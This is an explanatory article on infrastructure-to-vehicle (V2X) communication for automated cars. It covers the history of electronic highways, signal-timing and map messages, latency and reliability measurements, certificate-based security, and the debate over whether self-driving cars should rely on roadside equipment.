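# Infrastructure-to-vehicle communication for automated driving

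## What is infrastructure-to-vehicle communication?

Infrastructure-to-vehicle communication sends machine-readable information from roads to vehicles. For example, a car driving at 50 km/h will reach an intersection with traffic lights 150 metres ahead in about eleven seconds. A camera on the car can detect that the light is green, but not how long it will stay green. The computer that controls the lights has that information, at least when the lights follow a fixed plan, and a radio on the signal pole could send the car a message that its lane has six seconds of green left. The car could then start slowing immediately instead of braking hard near the line. The same radio could send the lane layout, a notice that roadworks have closed the left lane, or a warning of ice beyond the intersection. If the city has also mounted a camera or radar on the pole, the radio could warn of a pedestrian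 about to step out from behind a parked van, hidden from all the car's sensors.

Infrastructure-to-vehicle communication is part of V2X (vehicle-to-everything), the wireless exchange of messages between vehicles and other vehicles, roadside equipment, people or networks. V2I (vehicle-to-infrastructure) covers messages between vehicles and road equipment, in either direction, and V2V (vehicle-to-vehicle) covers messages sent directly between vehicles. The radio and computer on a signal pole make up a roadside unit, and their counterparts in the car make up an onboard unit. Even the first buyer of an onboard unit can get some use from V2I if the local road authority has installed roadside units, whereas a V2V warning requires a second equipped car.

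### Four kinds of road assist

A passive road assist is a feature that a machine can read but that transmits nothing, such as a lane marking, a coded sign or a buried magnet. The road authority needs only the paint, signs or magnets, while the vehicle needs a camera or magnetic sensor and software that recognises the pattern. The vehicle gets fixed information, such as where the middle of the lane is, what the speed limit is or how far along the road it has come. A magnet needs no power supply that could fail and uses no radio standard that could become outdated, but it cannot convey changes such as a lane closure that morning.

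Infrastructure-to-vehicle communication requires at least a beacon, which is a roadside radio or infrared transmitter that sends short messages to passing vehicles. The vehicle needs a receiver and something to act on the message, which may be just a display. The Federal Highway Administration's *Study of the Feasibility and Design Configuration for In-Vehicle Route Guidance* (1981) describes a British prototype from the 1970s called AWARE. Staff at a control centre chose a message, a wire carried it to the roadside, and an antenna under the road surface transmitted it to cars driving over it. A panel in the car lit up with words such as "CONGESTION" and "KEEP LEFT".

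A beacon receives nothing, so it has to send the same messages to everyone, but it can still guide drivers to different destinations. In the 1981 study, Sperry engineers compared one-way and two-way designs for route guidance and recommended the one-way design. The roadside transmitter would send directions for all destinations, and the equipment in each car would pick out those that matched the code its driver had entered.

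Two-way roadside units cost more for both the road and the vehicle. The road needs a transmitter, a receiver, a computer and a link to the signal controller, plus sensors if the messages are to cover pedestrians or cars without radios. The vehicle needs a full onboard unit that can work out its own position and transmit it. In return, the road equipment can respond to particular vehicles, for instance by holding a green light for an ambulance. It can also combine its own sensor data with what vehicles send, a practice called cooperative perception. These messages usually go by direct V2X, from radio to radio over a few hundred metres. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), a national plan for the technology, recommends direct V2X for safety uses that cannot tolerate delay and describes it as useful around corners and in dense fog.

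The last kind, network V2X, sends messages through a mobile network and a server. A vehicle needs a mobile connection, through either its built-in modem or the driver's phone. The intersection needs no radio, but someone has to connect its signal controller to the server. Someone also has to enter roadworks into the system and remove them when the crew leaves. The U.S. Department of Transportation considers network V2X better for information that must travel further, such as traffic and road conditions along a route. Each message passes through several systems before it reaches the car, and any of them can delay it.

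### DSRC and C-V2X

Direct V2X radios come in two families: DSRC (Dedicated Short-Range Communications), which derives from Wi-Fi, and C-V2X (cellular V2X), which derives from mobile telephony. The name C-V2X sometimes also covers messages sent over the phone network. *Co-channel Coexistence* (2020) dates the DSRC radio standard, which European systems use under the name ITS-G5, to 2010, and the first C-V2X standard to 2016–17. A DSRC radio needs no shared clock and transmits when it detects that the channel is idle, as *Performance Analysis of IEEE 802.11p Preamble Insertion in C-V2X Sidelink Signals* (2022) explains. C-V2X radios keep common time, usually from satellites, and transmit in slots a thousandth of a second long. The two families also build the radio signal differently, so each registers the other's transmissions only as noise. Cars with one kind of radio therefore cannot communicate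 with cars that have the other, as *Spatiotemporal Analysis on Broadcast Performance of DSRC with External Interference* (2019) notes. *Co-channel Coexistence* examines how common rules might let the two families take turns on one channel, but they still could not decode each other's messages. A bridge can receive a message in one format and resend it in the other, an option that *Survey of Spectrum Regulation for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2020) covers, but this requires more equipment. In the United States, the national radio regulator, the FCC (2024), requires the service to move to C-V2X and allows no renewed DSRC licence to run past 14 December 2026.

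### Warning a driver and driving the car

A car with driver assistance may turn a message from the infrastructure into a beep or a dashboard symbol, and the driver decides how to respond. In an automated car, the same message goes to the software that steers and brakes.

SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does the driving, although the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At Level 1 the car steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but the driver must still watch the road and remains responsible. From Level 3 upwards the system does all of the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 system may ask a person to take over. A Level 4 system needs nobody to take over as long as it stays within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions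 it was designed for. Level 5 has no such limits. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is important because roadside messages up to Level 2 help a driver who is already watching the road, while at higher levels there may be nobody watching who could catch a false message.

### Early electronic highways

At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors showed a model landscape of 1960 in which automatic cars ran along wide highways, but it explained almost nothing about how they would work. In the 1950s, the electronics company RCA developed a method in research led by the television pioneer Vladimir Zworykin. *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway*, by Zworykin and Flory, proposed placing wire loops under the road, each about the size of a car. The loops would detect every passing vehicle, whether or not it carried special equipment, and switch on antennas in the road behind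 it. The antennas would create a "radio tail" that followed the vehicle, and a car behind that picked up the signal would slow down. For steering, a cable along the middle of the lane would carry a high-frequency current, and two coils, one on each side of the car, would pick up its signal. If the car drifted, one coil would receive a stronger signal than the other, and the difference would operate the power steering until the two balanced again.

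RCA and the Nebraska Department of Roads built 300 feet (about 90 metres) of this system at an intersection near Lincoln and demonstrated it on 10 October 1957. *Hands off the wheel* (Hicks, 2021) recounts that an RCA employee drove with the windscreen blacked out and steered by watching the needle of a meter. A bell rang when he came too close to the car in front. Automatic steering followed in February 1958, when General Motors ran a Chevrolet for a mile along a buried wire at its technical centre in Michigan. By the early 1960s RCA had cars on a test track in Princeton that both steered and kept their distance, even with ordinary cars in the same lane. Brown's *Comments on an Electronic Highway* describes these functions as built into the roadway. The car carried coils to pick up the signals and electronics to turn them into steering, acceleration and braking.

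RCA put the equipment in the road because Zworykin and Flory wanted highway staff to maintain it and thought this was the best technical approach. They knew that nobody could convert a whole country's roads and cars at once, so they proposed starting with warning lights at blind curves, which would help even drivers whose cars had no equipment. The full system was never widely deployed. The Nebraska test cost the state only about $500, mostly for wire and its installation, but the history site Bunk gives contemporary estimates of up to $200,000 per lane-mile for guided highways, which might have added more than 40 percent to the cost of the Interstate system. Brown, who ran research and engineering at RCA, saw a second obstacle in the length of ordinary road and the number of cars without equipment, neither of which was going to change quickly while the other stayed the same.

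From the mid-1960s engineers tried a more modest task, giving drivers directions. General Motors' DAIR (Driver Aid, Information and Routing) used magnets in the road, arranged in a binary code that identified the location. The driver loaded a destination from a punched card, and a computer in the car read the magnets and displayed left, right or straight on. *A Communication System for Driver Aid, Information, and Routing* (1967) presents it as an advantage that the system needed the cooperation of the road authority but not of other motorists. General Motors built only demonstration equipment.

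Its next design, the Electronic Route Guidance System (ERGS), developed for the federal government, moved the computing out of the car. The driver dialled a five-letter code, the car transmitted it through a loop in the road, and a processor beside the intersection worked out the turn and sent it back. Saxton, who joined the programme in 1968, recalls tests at two intersections around Washington in *Mobility 2000 and the Roots of IVHS*. A planned installation at 100 intersections never happened because Congress cut off the funding. Saxton dates the cut to 1971, while French, in *Automobile Navigation in the Past, Present, and Future*, dates it to 1970 and considers the system technically sound but its roadside equipment expensive.

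West Germany tested a similar two-way system, ALI, on 100 km of autobahn, but Japan took the idea furthest. Its CACS project, begun in 1973, equipped 103 intersections in southwest Tokyo and linked them to a control centre so that the directions could take account of traffic. The Federal Highway Administration study gives results for four routes through the congested test area. Guidance cut average travel time by 14.2 percent for ordinary drivers and by 5.2 percent for professional drivers who already knew the area and its traffic. Four routes are a small sample, but the gap suggests that much of the ordinary drivers' gain came from knowledge of the streets, which a map stored in the car can also provide.

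By the 1980s, some cars could navigate without equipment in the road. The Etak Navigator, sold in California, tracked the car's movements with a compass and wheel sensors and matched them to a digital map on a cassette tape. In a survey from that decade, French thought it unlikely that the United States would return to beacons in the foreseeable future, though work on them continued in Japan and West Germany. Automated driving also moved toward onboard equipment, which could be used without waiting for roadwork. In 1987, a German research van drove itself for 20 km, at speeds of up to 96 km/h, using only cameras and onboard computers. Mechanix Illustrated's *Electronic Highway of the Future* (2017) describes the modern driverless car as a robot that carries most of its intelligence with it and relies on satellite positioning and stored maps.

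The Sperry engineers had concluded in 1981 that route guidance in most American cities would pay for itself mainly through static directions, which ignore current traffic. Onboard maps now provide those directions, and cameras, radar and laser sensors have replaced RCA's cable and loops. French noted that the maps of the 1980s lacked any established way of collecting live information about roads and sending it to cars. Some of the information in the opening example is still of this kind, including the seconds left on a green light, a lane that closed this morning and the pedestrian behind the van. An automated car can cope with many such surprises by slowing down and looking, which raises the question of what roadside equipment can add if the car can already drive itself.

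## How does a roadside broadcast reach a vehicle, and can the vehicle trust it?

A message that a lane has six seconds of green left is useful to an automated car only if it arrives in time, applies to the car's lane and matches the traffic lights. The radio link is only one possible source of error. In recent tests in Utah, some of the worst errors arose in the signal controller or the roadside unit, before the message was broadcast.

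### The main messages

Roadside units broadcast several standard types of message.

| Message | Contents | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Signal phase and timing (SPaT) | The current state of each signal and when it may change | 10 per second |
| Intersection map (MAP) | Lanes, stop lines, crossings and permitted turns | 1 per second |
| Traveller information | Roadworks, closed lanes, temporary speed limits, ice | Varies, often about 1 per second |
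| Position corrections | Current errors in satellite positioning | Often about 1 per second |
| Object list | Position, speed and type of road users that roadside sensors detect | 1 to 10 per second |

The SPaT and MAP rates come from the *Connected Intersections Implementation Guide* (2022), which the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE) and three partner bodies published for American road authorities. A car needs both messages because SPaT lists signals by number, and only MAP shows which number controls which lane.

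The object list is called the sensor data sharing message (SDSM) in the United States and the collective perception message (CPM) in Europe. It can include pedestrians, cyclists and older cars that have no radio. Chen, Bandaru and colleagues instead sent detections from a portable roadside lidar, a laser scanner, to a Level 4 automated car as basic safety messages, which equipped cars normally use to report their own position and speed.

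### From the signal controller to the driving software

When the controller changes the lights, it reports the change to the roadside unit, normally over a cable. ITE requires ten such reports a second, with an average delay of no more than 200 milliseconds. The roadside unit, or a small computer between it and the controller, converts the report into a standard SPaT message. The roadside unit then digitally signs the message and broadcasts it.

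The car's onboard unit receives the message, checks its signature and discards the message if the check fails. The car compares its position with the lanes in the MAP message to find its lane, then looks up the signal for that lane. The driving software can then combine the signal timing with camera data to choose a speed.

Under the 2022 guide, a SPaT broadcast may lag behind the lights by at most 300 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres. The radio accounts for very little of this lag. *Measurement-Based Performance Evaluation of SmartRSUs with Heterogeneous Antenna Architectures for V2X Communications* (Savarese, Cauchi and colleagues, 2026) reports average delays of about 1 to 4 milliseconds between a roadside unit in Modena, Italy, and a vehicle standing near it. USDOT's *Cooperative Intelligent Transport System Pilot in Finland* (2025) reports that the total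 delay for alerts such as roadworks warnings stayed below 100 milliseconds on a 1.7 km test track in northern Finland.

Object lists take longer to prepare because a computer must first find the pedestrian in the sensor data. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026), which describes a trial with automated cars, divides the delay into four parts: detecting the road user, sending the message, deciding what to do, and the car's physical response. A car at 50 km/h travels another 1.4 metres for every additional 100 milliseconds, whichever part causes the delay, so a faster radio cannot make up for slow detection.

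Utah Department of Transportation's *Enabling Trust and Deployment Through Verified Connected Intersections* (2025) provides the most detailed recent check of the whole path. The project tested a road near Park City that already had C-V2X roadside units. Engineers put a logging device in the signal cabinets to record the electrical signals that switched the lights and the radio messages sent out. They compared the timing of the two against a limit of 175 milliseconds, which is stricter than the limit in the 2022 guide.

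In one case, a roadside unit broadcast no SPaT messages for 18.4 seconds, even though the log showed that it had received all of them from the cabinet. A car at 50 km/h would have travelled about 255 metres in that time. In another case, a roadside unit delayed a message by about 6 seconds. These are the worst cases, and the department describes the faults as intermittent and the intersections as very close to passing. Still, none of the intersections consistently met every requirement, and the department knew of no connected intersection in the country that had been proven to do so. Road authorities cannot fix some of the faults themselves, because the controllers and roadside units need new software from their manufacturers.

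### Range and lost messages

Suppose a roadside unit has a range of 300 metres. A car approaching at 50 km/h covers this distance in about 21.6 seconds, during which the unit sends about 216 SPaT messages. If the car misses 30 percent of them and losses are independent, the chance of missing any given five in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent.

Five lost messages in a row make a gap of about half a second. Such a gap could start at many points in the sequence, so about three cars in ten would have at least one during the approach. This would rarely matter, because the last message to arrive already contained the expected time of the next change and the car can keep counting down by itself.

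Real losses are not independent, however, because V2X signals, at around 5.9 GHz, bend only weakly around large obstacles. If a truck blocks the path for three seconds, the car may lose 30 messages in a row. If each message independently had a 30 percent chance of being lost, the chance of losing any given 30 in a row would be practically zero. Yet 30 lost messages out of 216 is an average loss of only 14 percent, less than half the rate in the first example. The length of the longest gap therefore matters more than the average loss rate.

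The Finnish test delivered, on average, 90 to 98 percent of safety messages at ten per second. This is a good result, but it took place on a test track at reported speeds of around 30 km/h. The average does not show whether the missing messages were scattered or consecutive.

A building between a roadside unit and a car can weaken the signal. *LAST-V2X* (2026), a simulation of communication failures, assumes that this happens wherever a building rises above the straight line between the two antennas. The loss grows with the length of the blocked stretch and, up to a limit, with the building's height above the line. The simulation caps the total loss from buildings at 25 decibels, because some energy still arrives over the roof or by reflection from other buildings. Under the simulation's assumptions, a signal also loses 25 decibels when the distance grows eighteenfold, so a car 20 metres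 from the roadside unit but behind a tall building would receive a signal as weak as one received about 350 metres away on an open road.

Vehicles can block the line in the same way. The antennas in Modena were about 3.5 metres above the ground, lower than the top of a 4-metre truck. Mounting them higher helps, but a tall vehicle just ahead of the receiving car can still block the line. If a roadside antenna is 6 metres up and 100 metres from a car whose own antenna is at 1.5 metres, the line between them is only about 2 metres above the road 10 metres in front of the car, low enough for a delivery van to block it.

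Savarese and colleagues also measured the effect of the antenna. They mounted three roadside units on one pole, in an area with buildings and tree-lined streets, and drove an equipped vehicle within about 500 metres of it five times. A unit with a single combined antenna received the vehicle's messages reliably up to about 175 metres, while a similar unit with separate external antennas did so up to about 300 metres. The second unit still lost more messages in side streets, where buildings were in the way. A commercial unit on the same pole had the widest coverage. These ranges are for messages from the vehicle to the pole, but the three units ranked in the same order for signal strength in the other direction.

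ITE requires messages to reach a car at least ten seconds before it reaches the stop line, even if the car is going somewhat faster than the speed limit. One permitted way to calculate the distance is to add 7 miles per hour, about 11 km/h, to the limit. At a 50 km/h limit this gives about 170 metres, which the combined antenna would barely cover. At an 80 km/h limit it gives about 254 metres, which is well beyond the same roadside unit's range.

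Other radios also affect reception. *CooperScene* (2026), a study of shared sensor data over C-V2X, found that losses and delays varied as vehicles moved and as radios interfered or competed for the channel. A roadside unit that performs well on an empty street may do worse once most cars have radios.

### Finding the right lane

A MAP message describes each lane as a chain of points along its centre. The car matches its position to one of these chains and then follows the signal for that lane (Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study, 2025). ITE requires each point to be within 0.2 metres of its true location.

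The first point in each chain should be at the stop line, because a car may use it to calculate its distance to the line. The underlying message standard defines it only as the lane's closest point to the centre of the intersection, which leaves room for different placements. If a city puts the point 5 metres too far forward, a car using it at 50 km/h will calculate an arrival time at the line that is 0.36 seconds too late. That error is larger than the total delay the 2022 guide allows for a SPaT message.

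In Utah, engineers found that choosing the points by hand or with a map-making tool was highly likely to produce errors too large to meet the requirements. They developed software that compares a map with a laser scan of the road and suggests corrections. The scans cost $3,000 per intersection, and each round of signal-timing tests cost another $350 to $450, not counting the time needed to fix any problems. A road authority may also have to repeat the work whenever it repaints or moves the lanes.

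A perfect map does not help if the car is wrong about its location. In Modena, satellite positions were several metres off at times, and Savarese and colleagues note that commercial vehicles in the same area had similar problems. City lanes are often 3 to 3.5 metres wide, so an error of that size can place the car in the next lane. The car would then follow the wrong signal if the left-turn lane had a red arrow while traffic going straight had a green light.

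Position corrections address part of this problem. A fixed receiver whose location is precisely known measures the current errors in the satellite signals, and the roadside unit broadcasts these errors to nearby cars. This removes errors that the fixed receiver and the car share, such as those from the atmosphere, but not errors from signals that bounce off a building beside the car. The Utah project could not test its correction messages because the requirements for them were unfinished, and its report does not establish where cars need them. An automated car may have a better option if it can locate itself by comparing lane markings and buildings with a stored map.

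### Predicting a green light

Suppose a car is 200 metres from a red light that will turn green in 18 seconds. To arrive just as the light changes, it would have to travel at 11.1 metres per second (200 ÷ 18), or about 40 km/h. At 50 km/h it would arrive after 14.4 seconds and have to brake. In practice it should go slightly slower than 40 km/h, to make up for the distance it covers while slowing down and to give any cars waiting at the line time to move off.

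This works well when the signal follows a fixed plan, but many signals do not. An actuated signal changes its timing when detectors register vehicles or when a pedestrian presses a button, and an adaptive signal also adjusts its plan to the traffic.

If such a signal delays the green by 8 seconds to let a group of pedestrians cross, the car travelling at 40 km/h will arrive at a red light. If the car receives the update after 9 seconds, it has 100 metres left and the light will stay red for another 17 seconds. It would have to slow to about 21 km/h to arrive on green, which may annoy the drivers behind. The advice can also fail if the light changes early. If the cross street is empty, the light might turn green after only 10 seconds and red again 7 seconds later. At 50 km/h the car would have arrived during the green, but at the advised speed it arrives one second too late.

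SPaT messages allow for this by giving both an earliest and a latest time for each change. Under fixed timing the two are equal. Under actuated control they can be far apart, and ITE allows the earliest time to be just a tenth of a second ahead when the controller has no fixed minimum. If the red light in the example could end in anywhere from 12 to 30 seconds, the matching speeds would run from 60 down to 24 km/h, too wide a range to be useful advice. With more frequent messages, the car would receive each new decision sooner, but the range would remain until the controller had decided when to change the light.

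Once a controller has fixed the time when a green light will end, ITE requires it to provide that time, which helps an approaching car decide whether to stop. An emergency vehicle or a train can still interrupt the plan, and the Utah tests found that some controllers sent extremely wrong end times during such interruptions. At one intersection, all 114 yellow lights for traffic going straight had end times outside the permitted error of 100 milliseconds. These errors were already in the controller's output, and the roadside unit passed them on.

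### Signatures and certificates

A car has no prior relationship with most of the roadside units it passes, so it needs a way to tell genuine units from impostors. Digital signatures provide this. Each device has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. The device calculates a signature from the message and its private key. A receiver with the public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

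The receiver also needs to know whether the public key belongs to an approved device. To show that it does, the device sends its messages with a certificate, a short digital document signed by an authority. The certificate also lists what the device may do. A private car's certificate, for instance, does not allow it to broadcast traffic signal timings.

In the United States, the organisations and computers that issue these certificates form the security credential management system (SCMS). *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) lists its main tasks as enrolling new devices, supplying them with certificates, collecting reports of misbehaviour, and revoking the certificates of devices that should no longer be trusted. The U.S. Department of Transportation (USDOT) developed the first version with carmakers and security experts, and several companies now issue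 certificates for real deployments, according to USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security*. The European Union has its own credential system. A Finnish pilot used it to secure messages between a roadside unit and a vehicle in Tampere (Traficom, 2024).

Certificates create a privacy problem for cars. A car that only listens to roadside messages reveals nothing, but most onboard units also broadcast the car's position and speed. If a car always signed these messages with the same certificate, anyone with enough receivers could follow it around a city. Cars therefore use pseudonym certificates, which do not identify the vehicle or its owner. A car typically has up to 20 of them for each week, or about 1,000 a year, and switches between them, changing its other identifying data at the same time (Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study, 2022). The system also divides the work of creating and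 issuing certificates among several organisations to protect drivers' privacy.

Changing pseudonyms makes long-term tracking harder but not impossible. When one pseudonym disappears and another appears a metre further on, someone with receivers along the whole street could still guess that both belong to the same car. An ambulance that requests a green light has to give up anonymity because the signal must identify it. Roadside units need no privacy, so they use ordinary application certificates.

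### Authentic messages that are wrong

A valid signature shows that an approved device sent the message, but not that its content is correct. The wrong end times in Utah would have passed any signature check, because a genuine roadside unit would sign whatever its controller supplied. So would a map that nobody updated after a road crew shifted the lanes, or a pedestrian warning from a roadside camera that mistook a shadow for a person.

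The Utah project proposed that certificate providers mark a roadside unit's certificate as validated only after the road authority had shown that the intersection's messages met the most important requirements. A car could then ignore timings from untested intersections, or use them only for comfort. The policy was not yet in force when the project ended in August 2025. Even after an intersection passes its test, later roadworks could make its map wrong.

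Continuous monitoring could catch later errors. The project examined software that compares the signal messages with the movements of equipped cars. If many cars drive through the intersection while the messages show a red light for their lane, the timing or the map is probably wrong. This method needs enough equipped cars to show a pattern, and the department found that storing the data cost too much to sustain at large scale. The draft revision of SAE International's *Connected Intersections Implementation Guide* (2026) includes a simpler measure for planned work. Staff can mark a map as invalid while lanes are closed, but they have to remember to do it.

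### False messages and jamming

An attacker without a valid certificate can transmit false messages, but cars will reject them. Resending a recorded genuine message later should also fail, because SPaT messages include the time the roadside unit or controller generated them. The greater danger is an attacker who controls an approved device or the equipment behind it. A roadside unit will sign false timings from a hacked controller just as it signs faulty ones. ITE therefore also requires protection against unauthorised software and settings in the controller and the roadside unit. Work on securing the wider networks is still at an early stage in some places. *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection* (Hale, 2026) reports that Georgia Tech researchers began working with the state's transport department in December 2025 on ways to detect irregularities in its traffic control systems.

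Cars can also check whether a message is plausible. Examples of implausible messages from the Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study include a car that reports a position hundreds of miles from the receiver, and a signal message that shows conflicting green lights or a change time that has already passed. A device that receives such a message should report the sender. If the authority that runs the credential system agrees that the sender is unreliable, it adds the sender to a revocation list, and cars with the updated list ignore its messages. Revocation takes time, so a car still needs its own checks to catch the first false message.

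Onboard sensors provide some of these checks. If a message reports a green light but the camera clearly shows red, the car should stop. But a camera cannot confirm a pedestrian hidden behind a van, which is where a roadside message would be most valuable. One cautious rule is to let an unconfirmed message slow the car but never override a hazard that the car's own sensors detect. An attacker could then cause unnecessary braking, which can be dangerous in fast traffic, but could not make the car run a red light that its sensors detect.

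An attacker needs no certificate to jam the channel with noise, which can stop nearby cars from receiving anything. Signatures cannot prevent this. The car may have trouble telling jamming from a blocked signal or a broken roadside unit. It must treat silence as missing information, not as a sign that the road is clear. It can briefly continue a countdown from the last valid message, but after that it has to rely on its own sensors and drive slowly enough to stop for whatever they might reveal.

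## Does an automated vehicle need help from the road?

Automated taxis already carry passengers on ordinary city streets, so an automated vehicle can drive without special equipment in the road. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is putting driverless cars into 15 American cities, but that the cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle. Roadside help might make such cars safer or faster, or let them work in more places. Engineers disagree about how much difference it would make, and especially about whether a car should ever depend on it.

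### What the road can add

Cameras and laser scanners need a clear line to whatever they detect, and radar mostly does too. As the industry analyst Abuelsamid (2021) points out in *Vehicle-to-Everything Communications Spurred by Automated Driving*, they cannot see round the corner of a building or through the truck in front. Better software in the car cannot fully replace the view from a roadside camera. It might spot a pedestrian's feet under a parked van, but it cannot recognise a pedestrian if no light from them reaches the car.

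The road can also provide a second source for the state of a traffic signal. Andrew Ng and Yuanqing Lin, who then led research at the Chinese technology company Baidu, argued for this in a 2016 Wired essay quoted in Highways Magazine. They warned that a car may be unable to read the colour of a light when the sun is directly behind the light. The sun does not affect a radio message, whose errors have other causes, such as a faulty controller. If a camera mistakes red for green once in 100,000 approaches, and the message is independently wrong in the same way once in 1,000, a car that goes only when both show green will make the mistake once in 100 million approaches. The drawback is that the car will stop unnecessarily whenever the message is missing or falsely red, so it would still need permission to rely on its camera at intersections without a roadside unit.

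Ng and Lin also wanted construction crews to file their plans in advance and carry wireless beacons or phone apps that would direct automated cars. They called these "modest changes" to the roads. Ten years later, temporary conditions still cause trouble. Waymo suspended its San Francisco service in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). A message from a city crew or a water sensor could have routed cars around a known flood, but the cars would still have needed to recognise water that nobody had reported.

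Earlier warning helps even when the car could stop without it. Suppose a truck has broken down beyond a bend on a 100 km/h road, and the car can see only 100 metres ahead. If the car takes 0.3 seconds to react, it must brake at about 4.2 m/s² to stop in time, hard enough to alarm the passengers and surprise a driver close behind. If the car receives a message 300 metres from the truck, it needs to brake at only about 1.3 m/s², roughly as hard as a driver brakes for a red light.

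Help from the road could also widen a car's operational design domain. A company might exclude an intersection from its service around sunset because low sun blinds the cameras. A reader of Templeton's blog post *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* suggested that a connected traffic signal could make the intersection usable at that hour, and wondered whether other equipment could do the same on snowy days.

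Some advocates think that automated driving cannot get far without roadside communication equipment. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium (2019), which develops European V2X standards, called the technology "an inevitable requirement" for highly automated driving in the long term. AASHTO Journal's *AASHTO Files Comments to USDOT Regarding V2X Communications* reports that the association of American state road authorities considers communication essential for extending the range of vehicle sensing. Both groups have put work or money into V2X. In *How V2X communication supports autonomous vehicle development*, Wilkins (2026) argues that people expect machines to perform flawlessly and that current onboard sensors cannot meet that expectation. *Japan's automakers turn to vehicle-road coordination to advance autonomous driving* (Chiang, 2026) reports that Nissan, Subaru and Toyota have presented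 combinations of onboard sensors, cloud data and road equipment as a route to deployment.

In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2023) argues that every earlier change in transport required large changes in infrastructure, from Roman roads to air traffic control. He believes self-driving cars would have arrived much sooner if overconfident predictions about them had not stopped people from discussing how to instrument the roads. This can't be tested, but the history of RCA's electronic highway offers some support, since cars were steering themselves along cables by the early 1960s. Nobody built the roads those cars needed, however, which shows the weakness in his plan.

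### The case against depending on it

Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who has worked on delivery robots, argues that developers should improve the car until it can handle existing roads, rather than change the infrastructure. He calls this the "first law of robocars." A company that needs altered roads can operate only where they exist, and it has to wait for city governments, whose pace Templeton calls glacial. He expects software to improve much faster. As an example, he cites the navigation app Waze, which gathers traffic data from drivers' phones. Installing sensors along the roads had once seemed the obvious way to measure traffic.

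Even small gaps in roadside coverage would rule out many routes for a car that needs a message at every signal. If nine out of ten signals in a city had working roadside units, and the gaps were scattered at random, the car could complete only about 35 percent of routes with ten signals (0.9¹⁰). Even with 99 percent coverage, it could not complete about one such route in ten.

A car that must drive anywhere will meet roads without roadside equipment, so its cameras, radar and laser scanners must be good enough to drive without roadside messages. To use the messages where they exist, it also needs an onboard unit. Roadside help therefore makes such a car more expensive, but it may still make the car safer, as seat belts do.

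Companies that build automated vehicles have mostly sided with Templeton. The trade association ITS America (2021) gathered views from across the industry and found that participants generally saw no need for special infrastructure programmes, because they were designing vehicles for existing national road standards. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the company develops its driving system "for the world as it is, including when infrastructure fails". Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, uses the car's own sensors as its second source of information. Its *True Redundancy* describes one system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, intended to let the car continue safely on one if the other fails.

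The U.S. Department of Transportation has promoted V2X for many years. In comments on radio spectrum published by the federal telecommunications agency NTIA, the department nonetheless wrote that V2X "is not a requirement for deployment" of automated vehicles but could improve their safety and performance.

Templeton and Ng disagree less than their headlines suggest. Templeton had also proposed that road crews log their work on a phone before putting out cones, and he would add old phones to construction machines to report any machine that stood on a road for long. If a camera cannot see a signal, he would let the car query the city's central computer for the time of the next change. He accepts these aids because the car can manage without them. It still has to detect cones and machines, and it waits if it cannot confirm a green light.

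### A pedestrian behind a parked van

A car is driving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) past a parked van. It takes 0.3 seconds to react to a pedestrian and then brakes at 6 m/s². It travels about 4 metres before braking and 16 metres while braking, so it needs about 20 metres to stop.

Now suppose a pedestrian can step out from behind the van when the car is 12 metres away. At 50 km/h the car will still be moving at about 36 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian. To be able to stop, it has to approach at a speed v, in metres per second, for which

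0.3v + v²/12 = 12

If the pedestrian could appear 12 metres away, the safe speed is 10.3 m/s, or about 37 km/h. At 6 metres, it would fall to about 25 km/h. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the safe speed for 12 metres would be about 31 km/h.

A cautious car slows to 37 km/h whenever it passes such a van, even though there is usually nobody there. If it brakes and accelerates at a gentle 2 m/s² and stays at 37 km/h for 20 metres, it loses about one second. On a 500-metre street lined with vans, it would stay at 37 km/h throughout and take about 48 seconds instead of 36. A roadside sensor that showed nobody was there would save those 12 seconds, but it would hardly make this car safer, because the car could already stop.

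For a car that would otherwise pass the van at 50 km/h, help from the road improves safety. If the car is at least 20 metres away when it receives a message that someone is about to step out, it can stop instead of hitting them at 36 km/h. Real automated cars probably fall somewhere in between. A car that treated every parked van as if it hid a running child would frustrate the drivers behind it, so designers have to decide how unlikely a danger must be before the car can ignore it. Roadside sensors would give designers better information for that choice, which they could use to make the car faster, safer, or some of each.

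### When could a car trust "empty"?

A sensor's message that a space is empty must be much more reliable than its message that a pedestrian is present. If it wrongly reports a pedestrian, the car slows unnecessarily, but if it misses one and reports an empty space, the car keeps its speed and may hit someone.

The sensor also has to check more than the gap behind the van before it reports "empty". Once the car is within 20 metres, which it covers in about 1.5 seconds, it can no longer stop in time. If the message is already 0.3 seconds old at that point, a child running at 3 metres per second could cover more than 5 metres between the sensor's reading and the car's arrival. The sensor would therefore have to show that nobody within about 5 metres is likely to enter the road. That might often be possible on a quiet street, but rarely on a busy pavement unless the sensor could tell people walking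 along the street from people about to cross it.

A roadside sensor would have to report which area it had checked, and with what confidence, as well as the objects it detected. If it sent only an object list and the list contained no pedestrian, the space might be empty, or a van might be blocking the camera's view.

Under most plausible assumptions, a sensor that detects pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vans would need a detection rate far above 99 percent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a large fleet passes a million parked vans a day, and that once in every 100,000 passes someone steps out too late for a car at 50 km/h to stop. A sensor that detects 99 percent of these ten pedestrians a day would still allow one collision every ten days. To limit the fleet to one such collision in ten years, the sensor would have to detect about 99.997 percent of them, missing no more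 than about one in 36,500.

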